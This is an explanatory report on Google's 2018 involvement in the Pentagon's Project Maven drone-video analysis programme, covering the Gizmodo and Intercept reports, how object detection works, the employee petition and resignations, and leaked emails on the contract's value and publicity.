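# Gizmodo's March 2018 report on Google and Project Maven

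## Project Maven and what Gizmodo reported on 6 March 2018

On 6 March 2018 the technology news site Gizmodo published *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*, by Kate Conger and Dell Cameron. The article revealed that Google was working with the United States Department of Defense on artificial intelligence to analyse drone footage. The work was part of Project Maven, which the Pentagon had started in April 2017 to bring machine learning into military intelligence. Google confirmed its involvement the same day. Employees petitioned against the work that spring, and on 1 June Google announced that it would not renew the contract.

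Pentagon officials had talked openly about Maven at conferences for most of a year, and their remarks explain why they wanted help from a company like Google.

### More video than anyone could watch

A drone's ordinary camera produces full-motion video, a continuous picture of one narrow patch of ground. Writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Richard Shultz and General Richard Clarke, then head of US Special Operations Command, cite an estimate that drones sent back more than 327,000 hours of such video in 2011, or 37 years' worth. By 2017 Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, could collect roughly 700,000 hours in a year.

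Analysts had to watch the drone video, count cars and people on a screen, and type the counts into PowerPoint or Excel. Gregory Allen (2017), an analyst of military AI writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reported that a team working around the clock got through only a fraction of one drone's data, and that nobody ever looked at most of what the sensors recorded. When Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, visited Baghdad in 2016 and asked who was analysing the video from small tactical drones, he was told that no one was. Trajectory Magazine's *Acquiring Algorithmic Aptitude* (2017), an account of a speech by Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, described hiring 1,000 more analysts as "neither realistic nor feasible".

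In October 2016 the Pentagon's intelligence office formed a working group to find a way to automate the job. After two months the group concluded that the solution would come from Silicon Valley rather than the defence laboratories. Marine Colonel Drew Cukor had the idea of using AI on the drone video, and a colleague paid a San Francisco startup $120,000 to train a model on unclassified footage, according to Kraus (2026) in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. The resulting demonstration, which put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared, impressed Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense.

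Work signed the founding memo on 26 April 2017. The Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017) gave the team the first task of automating or assisting the analysis of full-motion video "in support of the Defeat-ISIS campaign", starting with "object detection, classification, and alerts". Shanahan directed the programme and Cukor ran it as chief. None of the six founding members was an expert in AI, so they first had to find people with that expertise.

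Cukor explained the plan to an industry audience that summer. His immediate focus was 38 classes of object that mattered in the fight against the Islamic State, and he hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work. The Department of Defense reported his remarks on its website in *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*.

### How object detection works

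Object detection software marks where an object appears in an image, names its class and gives a confidence score. In a budget document, the Department of Defense listed person, vehicle and weapon as examples of Maven's object classes.

People first have to train the software by labelling the objects in images. A neural network then adjusts its internal numbers until its output matches those labels reasonably well. For Maven's first training sets, people labelled more than 150,000 images one at a time. The team wanted a million by the end of January 2018, because a truck looks different depending on the altitude, angle and image quality.

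Suppose the trained software receives one frame of aerial video showing two vehicles and three people on a farm. The network processes the frame as a grid of pixels and returns a list of rectangles, each with a class and a score between 0 and 1. The scene and the numbers below are invented.

| What is really in the box | Class assigned | Score | On screen at threshold 0.50 | On screen at threshold 0.30 |
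|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pickup truck | Vehicle | 0.94 | Yes | Yes |
| Car | Vehicle | 0.81 | Yes | Yes |
| Man in the yard | Person | 0.72 | Yes | Yes |
| Shed roof | Vehicle | 0.58 | Yes | Yes |
| Woman in shade | Person | 0.41 | No | Yes |
| Bush | Person | 0.37 | No | Yes |
| Goat | Person | 0.33 | No | Yes |

Someone sets a threshold, and the screen shows only the boxes that score above it. At 0.50 the analyst sees four boxes, three of them right. The woman in the shade is unmarked, and so is the third person, who is under a tree and would be missed at any threshold because they never got a box. Lowering the threshold to 0.30 adds a correct box for the woman and wrong ones for a bush and a goat. The share of boxes that are right drops from 75 to 57 per cent, while the share of real objects found rises from 60 to 80 per cent.

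The analyst then checks the boxes and corrects the wrong ones. The software links boxes from frame to frame to follow an object as it moves. Maven used a second program, Minotaur, to work out the object's coordinates and place it on a map.

When the software raises a false alarm, an analyst has to look at the bush and dismiss it, and over hours of video this can use up the time the software was supposed to save. A missed object is harder to catch because nothing on the screen prompts a second look, and an analyst who relies on the boxes may search the rest of the picture less carefully. Missing a bystander near a target is a very serious error.

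Even when Maven's software correctly labels a vehicle, the label doesn't show who is inside. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, the software correctly detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars that draws on Manson's book, Shabibi (2026) identifies the occupants as three farm labourers on their way home. Two died and the third lost an arm. The US military rejected the survivor's claim of harm, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review.

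Shanahan's team also planned to work on wide-area motion imagery, which was harder to analyze and which Shanahan called the "PhD-level problem" that came next. It consists of repeated images of a very large area, up to a whole city, in which software can follow many vehicles and people at once. The Pentagon's system for this was Gorgon Stare, a set of cameras on a Reaper drone that can view entire towns.

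### Early results in the field

Maven met its deadline, and in December 2017 analysts tried the software on video from ScanEagle, a small drone. According to Government Executive's *The Pentagon's New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017), it correctly identified people, cars and types of building about 60 per cent of the time a few days into the trial, and around 80 per cent after little more than a week and six revisions. Allen wrote the same month that the military's intelligence users had strongly praised it.

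Later accounts are much less flattering. Shultz and Clarke say early accuracy was only around 50 per cent, with many false detections, and that the software had trouble telling men, women and children apart. According to Kraus's summary of Manson's book, special operators found the software useless and disconnected it; it "may as well have been in a closet". They later found some value in it with a contractor's help. During one live raid, an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. Even so, more than half of Maven's detections were wrong. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a third-hand account, says Manson put the first models' accuracy below 30 per cent in new terrain and at times below 10.

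These figures differ, probably in part because "accuracy" can mean several things. The invented farm scene yields anything from 57 to 80 per cent, depending on the threshold and on what one counts. Terrain also affects accuracy, and Shanahan said that the first site had more scrub and fewer buildings than the training video, as well as unfamiliar animals. The lower figures deserve more weight than the 80 per cent, which dates from the opening days of a trial that Shanahan's own team was running. Clarke's command was Maven's partner and had little reason to understate its results. False alarms also persisted. *Point, click, destroy*, another review of Manson's book, says that Maven was still producing ten incorrect detections per square kilometre long after its deployment in Ukraine.

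The sources also differ on where Maven was first deployed. Conger and Cameron placed the first deployment in the fight against the Islamic State, and the Pentagon had spoken of an undisclosed location in the Middle East. Kraus, following Manson, places it in Somalia, where American forces were mainly fighting the insurgent group al-Shabaab. According to Shabibi, Manson reports that Maven reached Iraq, Syria and Baledogle airbase in Somalia in the same month, which largely resolves the difference. It remains unclear which of these trials Shanahan was describing.

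### What Conger and Cameron found

Gizmodo's sources spoke anonymously because they were not authorised to discuss the project. The week before, someone had shared information about it on an internal Google mailing list, and the news had spread widely through the company. Some employees were outraged that Google would offer resources to the military for surveillance technology used in drone operations. Others thought the project raised important ethical questions about machine learning. The article gave no numbers for either group.

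Google's record gave employees some reason to be surprised. The company had bought several robotics companies and withdrawn one of them, Shaft, from a Pentagon competition. It had also bought the satellite startup Skybox, cut some of its defence contracts and eventually sold the business. BloombergQuint's follow-up, *Google AI Used by Pentagon Drone Project in Rare Test*, mentions both episodes.

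Conger and Cameron also noted that Eric Schmidt, who had just stepped down as executive chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet, chaired the Defense Innovation Board, which advised the Pentagon on technology. The board's members were described in its minutes as having an "advisory role" on Maven, and some people from the members' teams sat on the project's executive steering group. Schmidt had said the previous autumn that people in the technology industry worried that the military would use their products "to kill people incorrectly". The article neither claimed nor gave evidence that he had arranged Google's contract.

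A Pentagon spokesperson declined to clarify Google's role or confirm whether it was the only company involved, saying that Maven did not comment on the identities of contractors and subcontractors.

Google's participation was the new fact in Gizmodo's report. Most of the rest was already on the record, some of it for almost a year. Breaking Defense (2017) had published Work's memo in April 2017. The 38 classes came from Cukor's talk, and more than 100 companies had attended a Maven industry day that autumn, according to Air University. Much of the article's background on the project came from Allen, who had also put the total cost of Maven at about $70 million.

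### Google's statement, claim by claim

Google responded with a short, carefully worded statement and gave other outlets much the same one. Each phrase in it covers less than a quick reading suggests.

The spokesperson called the work "a pilot", which means a limited trial but doesn't indicate its size, its length, or what would follow if it went well. The term described only Google's share of Maven. The project's algorithms had been in use since December, and Cukor had publicly given a window of about 36 months to work out how to engage industry.

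Google was providing "open source TensorFlow APIs". TensorFlow is Google's software library for building and running machine-learning models, and an API (application programming interface) is a set of commands that lets a programmer's code use such a library. Anyone may download and use TensorFlow because it is open source. Vanian (2018), in *Defense Department Is Using Google's AI Tech to Help With Drone Surveillance*, noted that it was free and that developers used it to recognise things like cats in photos.

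The Pentagon did not need a contract with Google for that. A library is a set of tools, and someone still has to train a model on drone images, fit it to the military's video systems and retrain it when the terrain changes. Allen's article had described this work in some detail. Maven also had to build its own clusters of graphics processors, the chips that do most of the computation in training. If Google was being paid, it was presumably for its engineers' time, for computing power or for both. This was not clear from the statement, and began to become clear only later, when emails leaked.

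The third claim was that the software would help recognise objects "on unclassified data". This limited what Google's staff would handle but not where the results could be used, since the military can train a model on unclassified video and then run it on classified feeds. Conger and Cameron noted that Google, unlike Amazon and Microsoft, had no cloud product for information classified as secret, so the limit may have reflected what Google could offer as much as its own choice.

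The spokesperson added that the technology "flags images for human review". That matches how object detection works, and Cukor had said much the same in 2017, when he told his audience that AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon". But the phrase describes only the software's last step. After review, a confirmed detection might be used to count lorries or to plan a strike.

Most of the later argument was about the final claim, that the technology was "for non-offensive uses only". Earlier public statements about the project were hard to reconcile with this claim, although it is defensible in the narrow sense that software that finds a truck does not itself destroy it. In his memo, Work had promised "actionable intelligence" for a military campaign. Cukor had talked about increasing "the ability of weapon systems to detect objects". Allen, who admired the project, had warned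 that drone surveillance can help determine whether a person is taking part in hostilities and is therefore open to direct attack. The Google spokesperson also named no contract term or technical control that would hold the Pentagon to the limit, and said that Google was still developing its "policies and safeguards" for machine learning.

Manson's reporting eight years later makes the claim even harder to sustain. She writes in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare* that Cukor and his backers wanted from the outset to use AI to help target people and objects. She addressed Google's phrase directly in an interview with The Verge, *How Project Maven taught the military to love AI* (2026). She allowed that many operators wanted to save American lives and reduce civilian harm, and that analysing intelligence is in that sense not offensive, but said that in the wider sense the purpose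 was targeting. Her evidence concerns the Pentagon's intentions and does not show how much Google's spokesperson knew of them in March 2018.

### The Intercept's report of the same day

Within hours, Lee Fang published *Google Is Quietly Providing AI Technology for Drone Strike Targeting Project* (2018) in The Intercept. He credited Gizmodo with the story and added two substantive points.

The contract ran through ECS Federal, a technology staffing company in Northern Virginia, with Google as a subcontractor. Fang wrote that this arrangement obscured the relationship from the public. It also helps to explain how the work could escape notice while Maven's leaders were openly courting Silicon Valley. At a 2017 conference, Shanahan had joked that Google did not tell the Pentagon what it had, unless somebody from the company wanted to whisper in his ear afterwards.

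The other was a direct link to air strikes. Fang reported that a team drawn from several parts of Google was developing deep-learning technology to help analysts interpret images from the military's 1,100 drones "to better target bombing strikes against the Islamic State". He did not identify his source, but he noted that the Pentagon had already announced that intelligence analysts were using Maven's software for drone strikes against the group. His account is hard to reconcile with the term "non-offensive", and it makes Google's contribution sound much larger than access to a free library.

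Neither article gave the price of Google's contract. Allen's $70 million figure covered the whole project, and nobody outside had a figure for Google's share. The articles also omitted the agreement's start date, length and text, and the number of Google employees working on it. Neither reported exactly what Google was to deliver, whether its code was among the algorithms in the field since December, or whether any strike had used it.

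## The employee petition and the resignations, March to May 2018

Most people at Google learned of the Maven work only days before Gizmodo reported it. Word spread through the company in late February 2018, about five months after Google signed the contract, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018).

Some employees had known about Maven for much longer. The writer Ben Tarnoff interviewed one of the protest's organisers, who used the pseudonym Kim. Kim's inside account of the campaign is detailed but partisan, so its numbers and descriptions of the mood need some caution. According to Kim, a few employees objected as early as September 2017, and at least a dozen teams knew about the project by January. The objectors took their concerns to Diane Greene, the head of Google Cloud, and to the human resources and ethics compliance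 teams, which dismissed them. The objectors then described the project in a post on Google's internal social network.

The post drew many responses, most of them hostile to Maven. Greene replied that the work was strictly non-offensive, and many employees challenged her in the comments. The objectors were encouraged and helped write an open letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, which they asked colleagues to sign.

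Kim said about 100 people signed on the first evening and 1,000 within a day. Greene defended the contract at the company's weekly all-hands meeting that day. *Inside Google's Civil War* (Kowitt, 2019) dates the meeting to March. A woman who had left the Defense Department to avoid this kind of work asked what voice employees had besides the question session. Sergey Brin, one of Google's founders, told her that being able to ask was the voice she had, and that very few companies would allow it. Kim thought he was right about other companies, but said almost everyone who heard the remark found it tone deaf. Another 500 or 600 people signed that day and 1,000 more the next.

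### What the petition argued

The signers asked Pichai to cancel Maven immediately. They also wanted Google to write, publish and enforce a policy that "neither Google nor its contractors will ever build warfare technology". Global News' *Google employees ask tech giant to pull out of Pentagon AI project* printed their letter in full.

The policy would have covered much more than Maven, and the employees' letter did not define "warfare technology". Jeff Dean, Google's AI chief, had signed a 2015 letter against AI in autonomous weapons. In May, he told a Google conference that giving the military Gmail was fine but that other cases were harder, Mark Bergen reported for Bloomberg. A ban on warfare technology would have forced Google to decide which of those cases it covered.

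The signers described Maven as "a customized AI surveillance engine" that used wide-area motion imagery to detect vehicles and other objects and track their movements. This went well beyond Google's public account of open-source software that flagged images. "Customized" implies that engineers were building something specifically for the Pentagon. Software that tracks objects across a wide area can also show where people go and whom they visit.

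Laura Nolan, a Google engineer in Dublin, later gave a similar description. She told the Internet Health Report (2022) that a planned screen would let a user click on a house and see a timeline of its inhabitants' interactions.

Greene had assured employees that the technology would not "operate or fly drones" or "be used to launch weapons". The signers granted that this excluded a few direct uses, but answered that the military could easily use the technology to assist in those same tasks once Google delivered it. This is the strongest part of the letter, because everything Greene promised could be true and an officer could still use the software's output to choose a target.

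The signers also argued that Google could not "outsource the moral responsibility of our technologies to third parties". On this view, Google would share responsibility for a strike that its software had helped to plan, even if the Pentagon made every decision. The signers were objecting to a case in which Google knew the customer and the purpose, though their principle, taken literally, would also make Google answerable for any army that downloaded TensorFlow. Gizmodo noted that if Google was supplying only open-source software, the military could keep using it after Google left. Cancelling the contract would then end Google's part in Maven but might not deprive the Pentagon of much.

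The signers also predicted that Maven would irreparably damage Google's brand and its ability to recruit. They wrote that the public already feared "biased and weaponized AI", and that Maven would put Google in the company of the military contractors Palantir, Raytheon and General Dynamics. They did not accept Microsoft's and Amazon's work with the Pentagon as a defence, because Google had its motto "don't be evil" and a direct place in the lives of billions of users. They offered no evidence for their prediction. A few employees later refused to interview job candidates in protest, Kowitt reported, but this fell far short of irreparable damage.

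### How many people signed

The New York Times made the letter public on 4 April. By then more than 3,100 employees had signed it, including dozens of senior engineers, according to *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* (Shane and Wakabayashi, 2018). Gizmodo put the number at nearly 4,000 on 14 May. Reuters reported more than 4,600 on 1 June, in a story Firstpost ran as *Google to not renew contract with the US military for Project Maven* (2018). Kowitt puts the final total at nearly 5,000.

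Alphabet had 85,050 employees at the end of March 2018. The petition's signers equalled 3.6 per cent of that number on 4 April and 5.4 per cent on 1 June. Their share of Google's own staff was somewhat higher, since the headcount includes Alphabet's other companies. One employee told Bergen that the petition was among the largest in Google's history. Reuters reported that more than 700 employees also joined an internal online group called Maven Conscientious Objectors. Nobody polled the roughly 95 per cent who did not sign, so the number of signatures can't show what most employees thought.

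A Google spokesman played down the first total, saying that most people had signed before the company had an opportunity to explain the situation, according to an extract from the Times report in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *'The business of war'*. This conflicts with Kim's figures, which show that about 1,000 people had signed when Greene addressed the March meeting and at least 1,500 more had signed by the end of the next day. The letter also quoted Greene's main assurances, so anyone who read it had seen them. The spokesman's claim can be true only if he meant a later explanation, and even then about 1,500 more people signed between 4 April and 1 June.

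### Google's replies to employees

Google gave its longest explanation in three two-hour meetings, which were open to the whole company and timed for its American, European and Asian offices. Kim said management announced them a couple of weeks after the March all-hands. Employees talked in small groups and then questioned the executives. A woman who had worked at Google for 13 years told the executives that she no longer trusted them and asked why they had not consulted the staff. Kim recalled that the leadership found almost no support in the room. An attendee who spoke to Gizmodo described debate sessions with speakers on both sides, who stressed the difficulty of writing a policy on the ethical use of machine learning.

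Some employees feared that their work would help to kill people. Google replied in an April statement that the software flagged images "for human review", and that it was "intended to save lives" and spare people "highly tedious work". Greene had told Bloomberg in March that her division had only a "tiny piece" of Maven, and gave the example of scanning drone footage for landmines. Google also said that nobody used the software to identify targets or make attack decisions.

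The point about tedium was fair, but human review did not address the petition's objection to what the military would do afterwards. Landmines were also an odd example, because the Pentagon's own examples of what Maven looked for were people, vehicles and weapons.

One of Bergen's sources inside Google said executives also argued that if Google did not do the work, a less scrupulous rival would. The source called this argument "terrible". It has some merit, because Maven had several other vendors and would have continued without Google. But it assumes that Google would hold the Pentagon to better terms than a rival would, and Google had published no such terms. Kim said that when employees asked Google to stop until it had some, executives replied that ethics was a grey area and that they could not put the business on hold while they worked it out.

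Some employees supported Maven, as Laura Nolan, who opposed it, acknowledged. She said that many senior executives were also in favour and mostly presented the work as support for American troops. That argument had less appeal in a company with staff all over the world. Kim also mentioned colleagues who did not want the contract cancelled, but said that even they disliked a New York Times opinion piece that defended Maven on American national security grounds. There is no count of the supporters.

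### The resignations

On 14 May Gizmodo reported that about a dozen employees were resigning over Maven, the first known mass resignations at Google in protest at a business decision. Reuters counted at least 13 on 1 June. Tarnoff's introduction to the Kim interview says that dozens resigned but gives no list or date, so the lower figures are safer.

Many of the employees who resigned had written down their reasons, and colleagues had collected them in an internal document, which several people described to Gizmodo. Some thought that humans should be responsible for such potentially lethal work, and some that Google should do no military work at all. Others were at least as angry about how the company made decisions. They said that executives had become less open about controversial business and less interested in hearing objections. One had been "less and less impressed" over two months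 with how the company treated people's concerns.

The lack of an ethics policy made this worse. Around the time of the first Gizmodo report, Google had said it was drafting rules for machine learning and promised staff an update within a few weeks. Meyer (2018), in *Google Is Reportedly Drafting ‘Ethical Principles’ After Employee Fury*, still described the rules as a draft on 13 April. A month later employees had seen nothing. One told Gizmodo that the ethical concerns "should have been addressed before we entered this contract".

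Besides Maven, some of the employees who resigned cited Google's sponsorship of the Conservative Political Action Conference and its handling of diversity. One said they could no longer in good faith recommend that anyone join the company, and had begun to wonder why they still worked there.

Two people have explained their departures under their own names. Tyler Breisacher, a software developer who had joined in 2011, left in April. He told Bloomberg that management had not communicated clearly about the contract or about how the military was using Google's software, and that leaders had once listened to employees. *Tech workers now want to know* (Conger and Metz, 2018) reported that Laura Nolan left in June, so she was not among the dozen in May. She had worked at Google for nine years and had raised Maven with nearly every senior person she could reach. She told Kowitt that it was "such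 a betrayal". Her last straw was Google's AI Principles, published that month, which she thought left too much room for surveillance.

### Support from outside Google

The Tech Workers Coalition, a group of technology employees, opened its own petition on 19 April. *Tech should not be in the business of war* called on Google to break its Maven contract and on Amazon, Microsoft and IBM to stay out of military work. The organisers wrote that even "benignly-designed tech" had repeatedly led to unintended outcomes, so Google's "non-offensive" intentions were not enough. The petition closed on 1 June with 332 signatures.

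On 14 May, the day Gizmodo reported the resignations, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) published an open letter supporting the employees, written by the scholars Peter Asaro, Lilly Irani and Lucy Suchman. More than 90 academics had signed by its release, according to a Gizmodo passage quoted in Stanford CIS's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract*. The Register's *Boffins urge Google to drop military contract after employees resign* (2018) reported nearly 300 signatures a day later, and ICRAC's *Open Letter in Support of Google Employees and Tech Workers* lists 1,179 as of 25 June. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, and Terry Winograd, who had advised Google founder Larry Page at Stanford.

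The academics backed the call to end the contract. They also asked Google to support an international ban on autonomous weapons and never to let the military use the personal data the company had collected.

In their letter, the academics challenged Google's assurance about human review. They argued that as commanders came to see the software as reliable, they would be tempted to reduce the review or drop it. They noted that the Pentagon already planned to put image analysis on board drones, including armed ones, and wrote that drones authorised to kill without supervision were then "just a short step away". The worry about over-reliance is reasonable, but the claim about a short step is less convincing, because somebody would still have to decide to let the detection software fire a weapon.

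They were also concerned about "signature strikes", in which the military targets people because of patterns in surveillance footage rather than anything they are known to have done. They argued that more accurate software would not solve this problem, because an analyst can still wrongly conclude that someone is a militant even when the system identifies every person and vehicle correctly. Their fear for users' personal data was less well supported. They described what would follow if Google shared the data, but gave no evidence that it had done so or planned to.

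### The engineers who refused to build the air gap

Another protest from earlier in the year became public only on 21 June. According to BNN Bloomberg, which relied on four unnamed current and former employees, a group of influential engineers in Google's cloud division had refused to build an air gap, a security feature that physically separates one customer's computers from everyone else's on the network. Government agencies with sensitive data often want this feature, and without it Google risked losing parts of JEDI, a planned Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion.

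Colleagues called the engineers the "Group of Nine" and treated them as heroes. Bloomberg's sources said the refusal was a catalyst for the wider protests. Unlike the petition's signers, who asked management to change its mind, these engineers withheld work that Google wanted for future contracts.

According to Laura Nolan, a technical lead told her in late 2017 that her team would have to help build air-gapped data centres, which would let Google process classified information. When she asked why the company needed something so complex and expensive, he said it was for Maven. If she remembers the conversation correctly, people at Google were preparing for classified work months before the company told the public that Maven used "unclassified data". Her account and Google's statement could both be true, because the first stage of Maven could have used unclassified data and later stages classified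 data. Nolan told Kowitt that her work would have enabled future stages of the project.

The engineers won at least a delay. One person told Bloomberg that Urs Hölzle, Google's top technical executive, had said the company would postpone the air gap feature. Another said the group had reduced the feature's scope. It was unclear in June whether Google had abandoned the feature. It was not especially hard to build, and Google could easily have given the job to other engineers.

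## What leaked emails showed about the contract's value and purpose

On 30 May 2018 The New York Times published extracts from emails that Google managers had exchanged the previous September, when the company was winning its part of Maven. The Intercept and Gizmodo published more over the next two days. By then, employees had spent three months arguing about a contract whose price and terms few of them knew.

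The Times printed part of an email from Fei-Fei Li, Google Cloud's chief scientist for AI, and reported that Diane Greene had told a company meeting that the contract was for "only" $9 million. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018), published on 31 May, gave the most detailed account. It added the sales team's summary of the deal, the terms with ECS Federal and an internal timeline of the engineering work. On 1 June Gizmodo quoted Li at greater length and described a tool Google planned for watching a whole city.

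### What the money figures measure

Aileen Black, who led Google's sales to the US government, wrote in an email to colleagues: "Total deal $25-$30M, $15M to Google over the next 18 months." Some reposts attribute the email to Li, but The Intercept, which obtained the emails, attributes it to Black.

Fifteen million dollars over 18 months is $10 million a year. Google's share was between 50 and 60 per cent of the total, and ECS Federal presumably took some of the rest. Black's figure of 18 months looks right, because the contract began in September 2017 and The Intercept (2019) says it was due to end in March 2019.

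| Figure | Who gave it | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| $9 million | Greene, to employees in 2018 | Google's contract, with no period stated |
| $25–30 million | Black, September 2017 | The whole deal |
| $15 million | Black, September 2017 | Google's share over 18 months |
| $250 million a year | Black, September 2017 | Probably the Pentagon's future budget for Maven |
| $100 million | The Pentagon, April 2018 | Extra money for the whole of Maven |

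None of the outlets that reported both $9 million and $15 million reconciled the two figures. Greene may have been giving a yearly amount, since $9 million is close to $10 million, or Google's share may have shrunk after September, but both explanations are guesses. Google Cloud spokeswoman Jane Hynes declined to discuss the emails, except to repeat that the company's planned AI principles ruled out using AI in weaponry. On 5 June, *Google Staff AI Revolt Jeopardizes Pentagon Cloud Deals* (Bergen, 2018) still gave the contract's value as $9 million.

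The $250 million figure comes from Black's next sentence: "As the program grows expect spend is budgeted at 250 M per year." The Intercept took this to mean that Google expected its own revenue from Maven to reach $250 million a year. But the sentence is garbled, and it can also mean that Black expected the Pentagon to budget that much for the whole programme, since a salesperson would use "spend" and "budgeted" about a customer's money.

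The second reading, that $250 million was the budget for the whole project, fits the other figures better. Allen had put the project's total cost at about $70 million in 2017, and the Pentagon added $100 million the following April. If Google alone had received $250 million a year, that would have been 25 times its starting rate and more than both amounts combined. If Google had kept its share of 50 to 60 per cent, a $250 million budget would have brought it $125 million to $150 million a year, though Black made no such forecast.

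Other outlets mostly repeated the figure without this doubt. Bergen wrote that executives expected the deal "to top $250 million", and SiliconANGLE (2018) reported that the contract could grow to that amount. Engadget's *Google reportedly won’t renew its controversial military AI contract* (2018) referred to a budget, which was a little closer to Black's wording.

### Why a small contract mattered to Google

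Kate Conger, one of the two Gizmodo reporters, told PBS News Hour that $15 million was "not very much money at all" for Google. She said the idea was to get "a foot in the door" for much larger military contracts.

The emails support her. Black called the bidding a "5-month long race among AI heavyweights", which would put its start around the time Robert Work signed Maven's founding memo. One Google executive wrote that Amazon was among the competitors, and according to the emails, Amazon's cloud division already had some work related to Maven. SiliconANGLE reported that Google's cloud business was growing fast but was still far behind Amazon's and Microsoft's. A win against Amazon was therefore worth more to Google than the contract's price.

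Maven also helped Google with security certification, which a cloud company needs before government agencies will trust it with sensitive data. Google was behind Amazon and Microsoft here too. Black wrote that the Pentagon was "really fast tracking" Google's certification and called this "priceless". Gizmodo reported that Google sought and received authorisations that would let it work on other government contracts, so they would still be useful after Maven ended.

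JEDI was the largest of the possible contracts. Black wrote that Maven was "directly related" to a memo she had sent on 13 September about moving the Pentagon "aggressively to the cloud". The Intercept did not have the memo but thought it referred to JEDI. The subject fits, and the Pentagon had announced JEDI the day before the memo. JEDI could have paid its winner up to $10 billion over ten years, or $1 billion a year, a hundred times Google's yearly income from Maven.

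People familiar with the matter also told Bergen that cloud executives saw the small subcontract as a way to win more lucrative defence deals. Besides JEDI, Google's cloud division was competing for a ten-year, $8 billion contract to supply the Pentagon with email and document tools.

Google was unlikely to win either. Bergen noted that it had less experience than Microsoft, IBM and Oracle with the older systems that large agencies prefer. The Pentagon also insisted on a single winner for JEDI, and many people expected it to choose Amazon. The protests hurt Google's chances further. In April a senior defence official had described the company's internal ambivalence as "baggage".

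In October 2018 Google said it would not bid for JEDI. Fortune (2018) reported that Google objected to the whole contract going to one company and was not sure the work would fit its new AI Principles. Google was unlikely to win anyway, so its withdrawal is weak evidence of how much business it would give up for those principles.

### The debate over publicity

"It's so exciting that we're close to getting MAVEN!" Li wrote on 24 September 2017, in an email that Quartz quoted from Gizmodo's report. She wanted good publicity for the Pentagon's use of Google's cloud, but from a "vanilla cloud technology angle" that covered things like storage and security. She told colleagues to "avoid at ALL COSTS any mention or implication of AI".

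Li was worried that journalists would report that Google was "secretly building AI weapons", and called the subject "red meat to the media". She and Greene had been promoting what she called "Humanistic AI", and she wanted to protect that image. Nothing in the published extracts suggests that Li thought Google was building weapons. But Maven was an AI project, and leaving AI out of the publicity would have misled people about what Google was selling. After the Times printed part of the email, she reaffirmed her focus on "human-centric AI" and said that she would not work on AI weapons.

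Black was more willing to announce the deal and thought the "buzz" might help Google. She warned that the news "will eventually get out", partly because anyone can request federal records under the Freedom of Information Act. "Wouldn't it be best to have it released on our terms?" she asked. Until then she wanted the deal kept quiet, and in another email that September she planned a call "to reinforce the need to keep Google under the radar". Google had no press plan for the contract and never announced it.

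Black explained that the agreement with ECS Federal prevented press releases "without our mutual consent" and that the Defense Department "will not say anything about Google without our approval". When Conger and Cameron asked in March 2018 about Google's role, a Pentagon spokesperson presented the refusal to name contractors as ordinary practice. It may well have been, but by Black's account Google also had a say in what the department disclosed about it.

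It is less certain that Google became a subcontractor to hide its involvement. The Intercept (2018) wrote that the company had "sought to conceal the contract" through ECS. Jack Poulson, a former Google research scientist who studies defence subcontracts, made a similar argument in Marketplace's *Contracts between Big Tech and the military can fly under the radar* (2020), noting that Google does not appear in the federal procurement records. But he had also found several hundred subcontracts each for Google and Amazon, and more than 5,000 for Microsoft. Subcontracting is so common that no special motive is needed to explain it, though the secrecy clearly suited Google in this case.

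Poulson later reported in *Pentagon confirms erasure of Project Maven-related contract records* that the government had deleted the public entries for roughly $200 million of ECS contracts, including one for $142 million under Maven. A defence official cited rules that allow agencies to withhold contract data, including on national security grounds.

Conger told PBS that the executives had talked a great deal about how the public would see the contract and much less about its ethics. The published emails support her account, but they come from a discussion among Li and sales and communications staff. Communications staff could be expected to write about publicity, and Google's managers may have discussed the ethics elsewhere.

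### What Google's engineers were building

In March Google had described its part in Maven as a pilot to provide open-source TensorFlow tools. The internal timeline that The Intercept obtained describes a bigger job, including an October 2017 visit by General Shanahan to Google's Advanced Solutions Lab, where he met 50 members of the team working on the project. Gizmodo's emails gave a smaller number, at least 10 employees. The two figures may cover different groups, such as engineers assigned to Maven and everyone involved in it.

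On 27 October a team from Google Cloud visited Beale Air Force Base in California, a major hub for drone pilots, to meet Air Force data analysts "who will be the end users of our technology". Google's engineers were doing more than supplying a free software library, as they were continually working with the military to improve the product, including its user interface.

According to the timeline, the initial focus was "detection, classification, and (limited) tracking of certain classes of objects". That fits Google's public phrase "object recognition" fairly well, apart from the tracking. The engineers were also considering "more challenging use-cases", which the quoted passage does not identify.

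Google was also producing training data. In October 2017 it sent raw wide-area motion imagery to CrowdFlower, which pays people online to do small tasks such as labelling pictures, according to emails that The Intercept (2019) obtained. Google's engineers wrote instructions for the workers and improved them over the next month, and the labelling soon began to show results. An account executive at the company, by then called Figure Eight, confirmed its role in Maven. He said in a September 2018 interview that the workers did not know they were working for Google or the military, AI Business (2019) reported.

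Google's claim that it used "unclassified data" looks sound for this stage of the work, since anonymous online workers could hardly have labelled secret images. But its statement was at best very incomplete, because it mentioned only open-source tools, and labelling the Pentagon's own imagery to train a model is custom development.

The city tool was the plan that most supported the petition's description of Maven as "a customized AI surveillance engine". In emails that Gizmodo obtained, Google managers pitched a "Google-earth-like" system that would let a user click on a building and "see everything associated with it". The user could also monitor vehicles, people and large crowds across an entire city, which Gizmodo did not name. Google's AI would analyse the images in "near-real time".

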